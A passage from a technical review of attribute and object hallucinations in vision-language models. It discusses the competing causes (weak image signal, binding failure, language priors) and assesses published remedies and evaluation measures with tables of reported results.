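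CADMP also needs training on examples of hallucinations, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, training the detector on a different image collection, Pascal VOC, lowered its AUROC on POPE from 81.4% to 74.8%. Across the three models, the drop ranged from 4.5 to 10.2 points.

The most direct way to check whether a word depends on the image is to hide part of the picture and compare the word's probability before and after. If hallucinations mostly did not depend on the image, this comparison should separate them well from correct claims. On captions, it gave an AUROC of 72.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 66.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 57.8% for InternVL2.5-4B. The method may sometimes hide the wrong region, but many of the invented objects may also have depended on something in the picture.

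## What attribute errors show about a model

A model might call a brown dog black for three main reasons. The information about the dog's colour may be too weak by the time the model answers. The model may have detected black elsewhere in the picture and assigned it to the dog, which is a failure of binding. Or a language prior that associates dogs with black may have overridden what the picture shows.

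The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Likely wrong attributes | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak image signal | ones that look like the true attribute | a better encoder or a closer view |
| Failed binding | ones that belong to another object in the picture | showing the object alone |
| Language prior | ones that are typical of the object | hiding the cues that make the object familiar |

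The causes can also combine. When an image gives only faint evidence of an object's colour, a model may rely more on the colour typical of that object. Some tests can't separate the causes. For example, cropping a picture to one object removes the other objects' colours but also gives the encoder a closer view, so either change could explain a corrected answer.

### Scores with and without the image

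Many methods for reducing hallucination assume that the language prior is to blame. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether that holds for attributes. They asked questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" twice, once with the real image and once with a plain grey one. Before a model answers, it gives every possible next token a score, so each question yields two differences:

$$s_{\text{image}} = \text{score}(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}) - \text{score}(\text{no} \mid \text{image})$$

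$$s_{\text{blank}} = \text{score}(\text{yes} \mid \text{grey image}) - \text{score}(\text{no} \mid \text{grey image})$$

The model answers "yes" to the real question when the real-image score is zero or higher. The blank-image score is meant to measure how much the question alone biases the model towards "yes".

The test had 3,597 false claims: 1,690 about colour, 1,448 about material and 459 about state. Three models judged each claim, giving 10,791 cases. Zhang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each score and whether the model wrongly answered "yes". The last column follows from the error rates they report for each kind of attribute.

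| Model | Correlation: real image | Correlation: blank image | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.755 | 0.177 | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.760 | 0.066 | 26.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.066 | 36.7% |

They conclude that the visual signal explains attribute errors much better than the language prior does.

### A correlation that follows from the error rate

The high correlations are not evidence for this conclusion. The real-image score decides the answer, so the false claims that a model accepts are always the ones with the highest scores. Suppose it accepts a share *p* of them. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the ranks have a variance of 1/12, the errors have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. The rank correlation is therefore

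$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)/2}{\sqrt{1/12}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The error rates in the table give 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, which match the published correlations to three decimal places. The correlations add no information to the error rates, and they would be just as high if the language prior had caused every error. LLaVA-1.5 has the highest correlation only because it made the most errors.

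Zhang and colleagues describe the real-image score as the sum of a visual part and a language prior, and they note that subtracting the blank-image score roughly isolates the visual part. A fairer test would compare that difference with the blank-image score, but their main results don't include this comparison.

They also point to 278 cases in which the blank-image score was positive and the real-image score was negative. The models made no errors in these cases by definition, because a negative real-image score means the answer was "no". The cases show that an image can overturn a leaning towards "yes". Measuring how often it fails to do so would also require the number of wrong answers for which both scores were positive.

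### What the blank image shows

The low correlations for the blank image are more informative, because the definitions don't force them to be low. They show that the answer a model favors from the question alone poorly predicts which false claims it will accept. This counts against the simple explanation that the model ignores the picture and answers from the text.

Language priors may still contribute to colour errors. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for each word, the blank-image score helped predict which colour words a model accepts too readily, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words. For materials, the correlation was only 0.03.

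A model may also treat a blank image as a picture of nothing, which is different from having no image. Chodavarapu (2026, *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*) gave models counting questions with a grey image. Depending on the model, they answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of the questions, although 0 was almost never the right answer for the original pictures. Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that their scores were similar with black, white and random-noise images and, for two of the three models, also agreed with scores from text alone.

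Testing with a blank image also can't detect expectations that arise only once the model has recognised what is in the picture, and this limit is harder to avoid. For example, if a question mentions only "the jacket", the model needs the picture to tell that it is a motorcycle jacket, and therefore probably leather.

### Near misses and difficult materials

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. For colour and state, they found that the real-image score pointed in the right direction on average but was often too close to zero. They therefore changed the rule for answering, so that the model says "yes" only if

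$$s_{\text{image}} - \gamma\, s_{\text{blank}} > 0$$

where *γ* is a number they fitted beforehand. The table shows the effect on colour. The shares of true colours accepted follow from the other published figures.

| Model | False colours accepted | True colours accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% → 22.2% | 84% → 72% | 73.9% → 75.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% → 15.4% | 84% → 67% | 75.2% → 76.9% |
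| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 29.8% | 83% → 67% | 65.8% → 68.9% |

Under the rule, the models accepted far fewer false colours but also rejected many more true ones, so accuracy rose by only 1.2 to 3.1 points. For state, the rule lowered the false-positive rate by six or seven points in the two newer models and left it unchanged in LLaVA-1.5. These results are consistent with colour and state errors being near misses. They don't show what causes the errors, because a stricter threshold reduces wrong "yes" answers whatever the cause.

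Material errors were harder to reduce, and the new rule made no difference to them for the two newer models. Wrong labels account for most of the apparent errors on "steel", but not for most of those on "rubber" or "paper". They also explain few of the errors on "ceramic", whose error rate fell only from 32.5% to 27.5% when the mislabelled cases were removed. The rates for single words come from small samples. The figures for "steel", for example, imply about 44 false claims.

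To explain which materials are difficult, Zhang and colleagues divided each word's average real-image score by the spread of its scores and ignored the sign of the result. This ratio had a correlation of −0.916 with the error rate. But this correlation also follows largely from how the ratio and the error rate are defined. If a word's scores follow a bell curve centred below zero, the ratio alone determines what share of them fall above zero. That share is about 2% for a ratio of 2 and 31% for a ratio of 0.5. The ratio describes the errors on "rubber" and "paper" as scores scattered on both sides of zero, but it doesn't explain why they are scattered.

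In another experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the values inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B at layer 28 of 36, with the correct answers about materials as labels. It accepted false claims 10.8 percentage points less often than the full model, but rejected true ones 5.6 points more often. Some usable information about material therefore reaches layer 28 but doesn't affect the answer as it should. A "weak signal" can thus mean either that the encoder never captured the detail or that later layers failed to use it.

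### Subtracting the prior

If the language prior caused most attribute errors, weakening it should reduce them. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of contrastive decoding, which takes the model's normal scores and subtracts part of its scores under a condition meant to expose the prior. The table gives the false-positive rates for the version that uses a degraded image.

| Model | Colour: before | Colour: after | State: before | State: after |
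|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 25.9% | 25.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% | 35.6% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

The method made colour errors more common in all three models and did not clearly help with state. Another table in the same paper lists the colour error rates as unchanged, but the increases agree with the paper's accuracies and shares of "yes" answers. The paper also lists the material error rates as unchanged, but these figures imply that they rose to about 21% for the two newer models and 28% for LLaVA-1.5.

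Zhang and colleagues explain why the method can't work for the difficult materials. Subtracting a prior turns a wrong "yes" into a "no" only if the prior favours "yes", and for these words the blank-image score was zero or negative. The argument is sound, but it also applies to their rule for colour, which has the same form. If *γ* is positive, that rule could only have corrected a wrong colour where the model favoured "yes" on the blank image, so its success would be evidence that a prior contributes to some colour errors.

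A failed remedy is generally weak evidence about a cause. Contrastive decoding might fail because there is no prior to remove, or because a degraded image is a poor way to measure the prior.

### Attributes taken from another object

In the best-known example of failed binding, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a picture of a lemon and an eggplant and had it choose a colour to complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is". CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the eggplant.

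They repeated the test with 494 pictures, each showing two kinds of fruit or vegetable, and gave CLIP five colours to choose from. CLIP was almost always right about the colour of a single object. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and it gave the other object's colour about 80% of the time.

Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. If the picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its usual yellow, so adding "purple" makes the sentence cover the eggplant as well. This explanation requires that CLIP fails at binding, or matching each colour to its object, and that it has learned to link eggplants with purple. To break that link, they used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP then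 chose each of the two colours in the picture about equally often. It had detected both colours but could not tell which belonged to which object, so binding failed even without the learned link.

The result doesn't apply directly to models that write descriptions. CLIP only scores how well a whole sentence matches a whole picture, whereas a vision-language model receives separate information about each patch of the image. Of the models that Yamada and colleagues tested, those trained to generate text showed a weaker effect, and OFA, which was trained only to generate text, showed almost none.

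Later studies did find binding errors in models that generate text. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) varied the number of objects in artificial scenes and how many features they shared. In a scene with a red square, a red circle and a blue square, for example, a model can easily combine features of different objects and report a blue circle that isn't there. When GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 described the scenes, errors were most common where shared features made such swaps most likely. Errors also increased with the number of objects, so binding was not the only difficulty. But a weak image signal alone would not explain the effect of shared features.

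*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) looked for the mechanism behind attribute errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model had to find a particular object, its misdirected attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. The model appears to represent colours and shapes separately, so objects that share a colour or shape have overlapping representations that interfere with each other.

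If models make attribute errors because they attach attributes to the wrong objects, separating the objects should reduce those errors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models describing patterns in a grid made significantly fewer errors when researchers split the grid into separate images. This fits the binding account, although each cell may also have been easier to see on its own. The borrowed attributes in H-POPE gave weaker evidence, since they clearly increased false answers in only one of the three models.

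### What the encoder contributes

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of LLaVA separately. It used CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, to match pictures with true and false statements. CLIP's accuracy was 83% to 87% for statements about objects but only 62% for attributes and 60% for relations.

This suggests that the encoder represents attributes less clearly than objects, but it probably understates what LLaVA can get from the encoder. Matching a whole picture to a sentence doesn't reveal everything the image patches contain. The 13B version of LLaVA scored 91% on the random version of POPE, for example, while CLIP itself scored 83%.

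In another test, LLaVA's language model received the labels as text, without the image. The table compares its accuracy with the full model's.

| Model | Objects: image | Objects: text | Attributes: image | Attributes: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 87.4% | 100% | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.3% | 99.7% | 56.0% | 75.4% |

The language model answered almost every question about objects correctly when it was given a list of the objects, but it still got a quarter to a third of the attribute questions wrong when it was given a list of attributes as well. So a poor encoder can't be the only source of error. The questions may cause some of the errors, because they come from Visual Genome's sparse labels and can be ambiguous. For example, "the dog" could mean either of two dogs in a picture.

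Replacing the encoder is a more direct test. Wang, Li and colleagues fitted a LLaVA-1.5 model with different encoders and gave it pairs of captions, one correct and one in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a single error. The model made an error if it assigned a higher probability to the wrong caption. The table gives the error rates for four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Absent object | Colour | Action | Count | Place in the picture | Position relative to another object |
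|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.04% | 4.39% | 4.73% | 7.25% | 11.02% | 10.27% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.21% | 1.67% | 1.17% | 3.76% | 11.19% | 8.41% |
| DINOv2 | 2.81% | 1.11% | 0.95% | 4.16% | 8.09% | 6.99% |
| Vary | 4.96% | 11.50% | 1.17% | 5.64% | 14.11% | 9.82% |

The model made about a quarter as many colour errors and a fifth as many errors about actions with DINOv2 as with CLIP, which captures less fine detail. However, it was slightly worse at rejecting absent objects with DINOv2. It made by far the most colour errors with Vary, an encoder trained to read text. The language model started out the same each time, so a language prior alone would not produce these differences.

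The model only had to compare two finished captions, so these rates don't show how often it makes each error in its own descriptions. The training after each swap also changed the language model, so the models differed in more than their encoders. Even so, the rates for colour and absent objects moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the two errors depend on different visual information. Chodavarapu also found no sign of a common cause. Across 200 images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about colours, counts and relations had a correlation of −0.05 with its error rate on questions about whether objects were present. This measurement is noisy because each image had only a few questions.

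### When the usual answer is wrong

A language prior is easiest to detect when the picture contradicts it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg, a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models were asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

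All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers gave the usual number. For animals, accuracy was only 2%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. If the models had merely counted badly, their errors should have been spread over other numbers too.

Two further results support the explanation that models answer from prior expectations. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another two to six points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Part of that gain may come from better perception, because the object also stands out more without a background.

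Vo and colleagues report that a simple classifier could predict the number of legs from image encoders with 95% accuracy, so the information seems to be available. But the classifier must have used encoders from other models, since the companies behind these five don't release theirs, and it may have detected traces of the editing as well as the legs.

These questions also show that a blank-image test can miss expectations that depend on the picture. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so the model can't expect four legs until it has seen the puma. An expectation can even come entirely from the picture. Vo and colleagues made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested in 43% of their answers, although they couldn't have learned the pattern from text.

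Some newer models do much better with unusual counts, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in CDH-Bench. But some alterations are easier to see than others. A chicken with six wings, for example, is more obvious than a puma with one extra leg.

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to other attributes. They edited 639 photographs so that an object lost a typical attribute. In one, a squirrel's soft grey fur became spiky quills. The best of the 13 open models answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. The main results don't include accuracy on the unedited photographs, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the unusual attributes.

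The wording of the question also had a large effect:

| Type of question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| States the usual attribute first, then asks what the picture shows | 78.1% |
| Asks directly | 67.7% |
| Assumes the usual attribute | 51.1% |
| Offers the usual attribute or an absurd one | 22.5% |

An example of the last type asks whether the squirrel's fur is soft and grey or liquid, when the right answer is neither. A model may fail this question because it tends not to reject both options, not because it associates squirrels with grey fur. Stating the usual attribute first also raised accuracy, when it should have lowered it if models simply followed whatever the text made likely.

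Zhou, Jia and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors from the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. It attributed 83% of them to the model either stating the usual attribute without looking closely or projecting it onto the object. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three specific categories described a model following a prior, so an error caused by poor vision could only go under "other".

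### Colour, count, state and position

The mix of causes behind errors differs between attributes. Chodavarapu gave three models multiple-choice questions about colour, count and position, with the real image and with a grey one. Each question had three options, so guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

| Model | Colour: image | Colour: grey | Count: image | Count: grey | Position: image | Position: grey |
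|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.2% | 34.3% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 28.4% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.0% | 40.0% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | 77.1% | 54.3% | 37.4% | 25.9% | 41.9% | 39.9% |

The colour questions used different photographs from most of the other questions, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. Three newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, still scored only 40% to 51% on position and 39% to 45% on count.

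Providing the image raised the models' colour accuracy by 22 to 39 points, so they do use it. This result and the effect of changing the encoder make weak or imprecise visual information the best-supported explanation for ordinary colour errors. Binding, or matching each colour to the right object, matters when several objects have different colours. A prior about an object's usual colour matters when the object has an unusual one. A prior also helps in ordinary cases, as Idefics2 got 54.3% of the colours right without the image.

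Wrong counts have at least two causes. When a familiar thing has a fixed number of parts, the errors follow the usual number, which suggests that the model relies on a prior. A prior can't explain errors in counting a crowd of similar objects, because a crowd has no usual number. In ReactBench's crowded pictures, models gave the exact count only 23.8% of the time but chose the right range 50.9% of the time, which suggests that they could estimate the number of objects but not count them exactly. Zhou, Jia and colleagues tested 11 models with and without written reasoning before the answer. The reasoning lowered accuracy on the crowded pictures for all 11 models but raised it on the altered attributes for 9 of them.

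There is much less evidence about state. Zhang and colleagues' data include only 459 false claims about it, and they found that many of these were near misses. Errors about actions also dropped when the encoder changed. Both results suggest that the image signal is often too weak. But actions are only one kind of state, and neither result shows whether a model that calls closed umbrellas open has misread the picture or relied on how umbrellas usually look.

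On position questions, the models in the table did little better with the image than with a grey one, and their answers to the grey image were close to guessing, so they had neither a strong prior nor much success in using the picture. The encoder may still have supplied the information they needed. Chodavarapu trained the models on 682 multiple-choice questions about position and tested them on a separate benchmark, CV-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 87.1%, while its accuracy without the image stayed near 50%. Idefics2 rose only from 63.8% to 68.7%, but the training had changed only its language model, so the gain must have come from better use of what the encoder already provided.

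The training may also have taught the models some of the vocabulary of position. When LLaVA-NeXT trained only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, so at least part of what it learned applied beyond left and right. But the improvement depended heavily on the question format. On true/false statements about position, LLaVA-NeXT gained only about three points and the other two models gained nothing.

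## Whether reducing one error reduces the other

If object hallucinations and attribute errors had the same cause, a remedy that removed it would reduce both. Results from published remedies can therefore help test whether the cause is shared, but they are easy to misread. A remedy can reduce both errors because its training data contain examples of both, even if the causes are separate. It can also make a model more likely to reject any claim, which reduces both errors without making the model use the image better. If only one error falls, the training data may have contained poor examples of the other. Training on one error and measuring the other is more informative, but few papers do this.

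### Three kinds of remedy

One approach is to train the model on questions whose answer is "no". Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, argue that models say "yes" too readily because their training data contains almost no false statements. They had GPT-4 write 400,000 training examples. The false examples mention an absent object, give a present object the wrong attribute, or misstate a fact.

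Contrastive decoding, which Zhang and colleagues tested on attributes, changes only how a model picks the next token. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice, once with the image and once with a noisy copy. Each possible token *w* then gets a new score:

$$\text{new score}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}(w \mid \text{image}) - \alpha\,\text{score}(w \mid \text{noisy image})$$

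Here *α* sets how much to subtract. Leng and colleagues use an attribute, colour, to show the prior that this subtraction is meant to remove. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less likely and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green".

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Yu and colleagues use the model's own text, corrected by a person, as the better answer, and give the corrected words five times as much weight as the rest. Han and colleagues use no human judgments. Their model writes three descriptions of an image, then answers short yes/no questions about the claims in each. The preferred description is the one with the fewest claims that its answers contradict.

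### Results by type of error

The table compares models before and after three remedies. Wang, He and colleagues trained models on image captions that ChatGPT had rewritten several times using the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

| Remedy and model | Measure | Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False examples, mPLUG-Owl (Liu and colleagues) | F1 on AMBER | 0.29 → 0.81 | 0.34 → 0.70 |
| Same | MME score out of 200 | existence: 120 → 165 | colour: 55 → 165 |
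| Rewritten captions, MiniGPT-4 (Wang, He and colleagues) | F1 | 41.3% → 48.6% | 60.2% → 72.2% |
| Human corrections, Muffin (Yu and colleagues) | answers with an error | 33.6% → 21.9% | position: 16.4% → 7.5%; number: 26.0% → 14.4% |

Both errors fell in every row, but all three remedies trained on objects and attributes together, so separate causes would predict the same result.

Liu and colleagues also compare their model with LLaVA-1.5, which scored 0.83 on existence and 0.64 on attributes. They credit their model's lead on attributes to the false examples. But LLaVA-1.5 is a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

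Answering "no" more often can also raise a model's AMBER scores. A model that always answered "no" would get an F1 of about 0.67 on attributes, close to the 0.70 in the table. The results on MME are better evidence. Over all its tasks, the trained mPLUG-Owl accepted more of the true claims (69%, up from 62%) and fewer of the false ones (22%, down from 45%), so it had learned more than to answer "no". This improvement depends on the mix of training examples. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on examples with false claims, it correctly answered only 10% of the questions about true claims in their test, compared with 92% after training on an equal mix.

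### Better judgment or more "no" answers

Han and colleagues report AMBER results by type for six remedies, all of which they describe as based on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Five train the model on some form of feedback about its answers. The sixth, Less-is-more, restricts the model to objects it is confident about.

To see whether a model has become better at judging attributes, one can use a measure from research on perception:

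$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) - z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones has a *d′* of 0. If the model's scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, *d′* stays the same when only the threshold for answering "yes" changes. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and recall, given that about half of AMBER's attribute claims are true.

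| Model | Absent objects rejected | False attributes rejected | Attribute accuracy | True attributes accepted | *d′* for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no remedy | 71.5% | 51.0% | 72.0% | 93% | 1.5 |
| AMP-MEG | 56.6% | 54.7% | 73.3% | 92% | 1.5 |
| Less-is-more | 81.7% | 68.9% | 76.4% | 84% | 1.5 |
| Han and colleagues | 91.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 77% | 1.4 |
| BPO | 72.6% | 72.7% | 69.6% | 67% | 1.0 |
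| RLAIF-V | 90.4% | 64.4% | 68.4% | 72% | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 62.6% | 74.6% | 66.3% | 58% | 0.9 |

Every remedy made the model reject more attributes, both false and true. None clearly raised *d′*. RLAIF-V, which learns from a larger model's judgments of individual claims, rejected far more absent objects but became less accurate about attributes. Its attribute F1 still rose, from 64.6% to 67.0%, because AMBER's F1 rewards "no" answers.

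Han and colleagues' method raised LLaVA-1.5's attribute accuracy by 4.5 points, but a neutral threshold for saying "yes" would alone have brought the model to about 77%. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the same method raised the rejection of absent objects from 79.1% to 88.2%, while sensitivity to attributes (*d′*) rose only from 1.5 to 1.6.

AMBER has no questions about present objects, so it can't be used to test in the same way whether these models got better at judging objects, but the descriptions suggest that one of them did. Han and colleagues' method reduced the share of hallucinated object mentions to 2.0%, from 6.5% or 7.8% depending on which of the paper's baselines one uses. Coverage hardly changed (51.4% before, 50.2% after). So the method improved what the model said about objects without making it better at telling true attributes from false ones.

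The smaller improvement on attributes could come from a worse training signal rather than a separate cause. In a manual check of LLaVA-1.5's short answers, a "no" was right 94% of the time for existence and 80% of the time for attributes. A method that learns from those answers would reduce attribute errors less even if both kinds of error had the same cause.

Training aimed directly at attributes can raise *d′*. Tan and colleagues built a model that combines each photograph of a face with eight generated views of it. The extra views raised the model's average accuracy by only 1.2 points, while training on false statements raised it by 12.2. With that training, the model accepted 19% of the false attributes, down from 46%, and 76% of the true ones, down from 79%. Its *d′* rose from 0.9 to 1.6.

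Some of this gain may come from the wording of the questions, because the training and test questions came from the same pool and some of the opposites in the false questions may have given away the answer. The test also can't show whether the gain carried over to absent objects.

### Contrastive decoding and "yes" answers

Some remedies shift a model towards "yes" instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared four contrastive methods on yes/no questions about objects.

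| Method | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 41.2% | 83.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 43.5% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 43.6% | 84.7% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 41.5% | 84.5% |

Visual contrastive decoding, the method of Leng and colleagues, made the model accept more absent objects than it did untreated. SID did too, but its accuracy was higher than that of AvisC, the only method that improved on both kinds of question. A reader comparing the two by accuracy alone would therefore choose SID.

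Zhang and colleagues found that contrastive decoding also raised false acceptances for colour, so both errors became more common. For objects at least, the increase is explained by a greater tendency to answer "yes", so the fact that both errors rose is poor evidence that they share a visual cause.

Even a real drop in object hallucination may not come from the subtraction. Leng and colleagues also discard every token that, given the clear image, is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. Chen, Li and colleagues tested four contrastive methods with and without this filter. Adding it lowered CHAIR scores every time, although the subtraction stayed the same.

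### Results that cover only objects

Papers often claim to reduce hallucination in general when most of their evidence is about objects. Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reallocation*, shift some of a model's attention from the words it has already written back to the image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the share of hallucinated object mentions on AMBER from 6.1% to 3.2% and left coverage at about 51%. This is a good result for objects, but they ran only the description half of AMBER, which doesn't measure attribute errors. Readers who know that AMBER covers attributes could wrongly assume that those errors fell too.

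Their other tests cover more than objects. On MMHal-Bench, the method improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on seven of eight question types. The score for attributes alone is weak evidence, since each type has only 12 questions and GPT-4 grades the answers. In another test, GPT-4o rated the correctness of whole descriptions. The average rose from 3.22 to 3.40 out of 5, but a single rating can't show which error became less common.

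### Shorter and vaguer descriptions

A model can also make fewer errors by saying less. Suppose the model in the earlier example had written only "There is a dog, a table, some umbrellas and a cat." Its five attribute errors would be gone, although it would be no better at identifying the dog's colour. The hallucinated cat would still be one of the four objects mentioned, so CHAIR would still be 25%. A researcher who counted errors per description would conclude that the remedy reduced attribute errors but not object hallucination.

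Something similar may have happened with the data from Liu and colleagues, who removed all training answers longer than 30 words. Yu and colleagues tested a model trained on these data. It made position errors in 11.6% of its answers, a lower rate than any other open model in the comparison except Yu and colleagues' own. But it made object errors in 43.2%, the second-highest rate, and had the lowest score for detailed description. It may have made few position errors because its answers included little about position.

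The ranking rule of Han and colleagues also favours short descriptions, because a text with fewer claims gives the model fewer to deny. They tried requiring the preferred description to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one:

| Training | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Fewest denied claims | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Same, with at least as many claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

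With the extra requirement, the model named more of the real objects, but hallucination fell much less. The requirement also removed 53% of the training pairs, which may partly explain the smaller reduction.

Contrastive decoding instead makes descriptions more detailed. Chen, Li and colleagues found that all five methods they tested increased the density of adjectives, adverbs, numbers and spatial expressions. A model could then make more attribute errors per description even if each attribute claim were as reliable as before.

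Extra attributes can also change the object hallucination score. When the researchers gave a model an opening with more attributes but no more objects, the share of continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated hardly changed (23.7% and 24.1%), so the continuations probably named more objects.

Different measures expose each of these effects:

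| What the remedy may have changed | Score that improves anyway | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model says "no" more often | false claims rejected | share of "yes" answers, with the share of true claims accepted |
| It names fewer objects | CHAIR | coverage |
| It gives fewer details | attribute errors per description | number of attribute claims made |

Coverage, the usual check on descriptions, counts only objects, so the model that wrote "There are a dog, a table, some umbrellas and a cat" would have full coverage even though it mentions no attributes. Counting the attribute claims would show the loss of detail, and dividing the number of attribute errors by that count would show whether the remaining claims had become more reliable.

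### Training on one error and measuring the other

Han and colleagues come closest to testing whether reducing one error reduces the other. They trained LLaVA-1.5 separately on two kinds of data: descriptions ranked only by claims that objects exist, and answers to questions, ranked mainly by claims about attributes and relations.

| Training data | Accuracy on all AMBER questions | Object mentions that are hallucinated |
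|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 6.5% |
| Object claims in descriptions | 79.0% | 2.5% |
| Attribute and relation claims in answers | 75.1% | 7.3% |
| Both | 80.4% | 2.0% |

Training on attributes and relations made the model slightly better at answering questions but slightly more prone to mention absent objects in descriptions. If the two errors had one cause, and this training had reduced it, object hallucinations should have fallen. The last row complicates this inference, because the same data helped a little when the model also trained on object claims. The two kinds of data also differ in format, so a model trained on answers may not have applied what it learned when writing descriptions.

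In the results of Yu and colleagues, one kind of error also fell without the others. Before using the human corrections, they trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with answers written by people. On the 146 test prompts, this reduced answers with a wrong number from 38 to 25, while object errors (49 before, 50 after) and position errors (24 before, 25 after) stayed about the same. Adding the corrections then reduced object errors to 32 and position errors to 11, but wrong numbers only to 21.

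Compared with the full method, cropping the training pictures at random gave fewer object errors (27 instead of 32) but more position errors (20 instead of 11). The counts are small, so the difference in object errors could be chance. The rise in position errors makes sense, because cropping changes where things are in the picture while the text stays the same.
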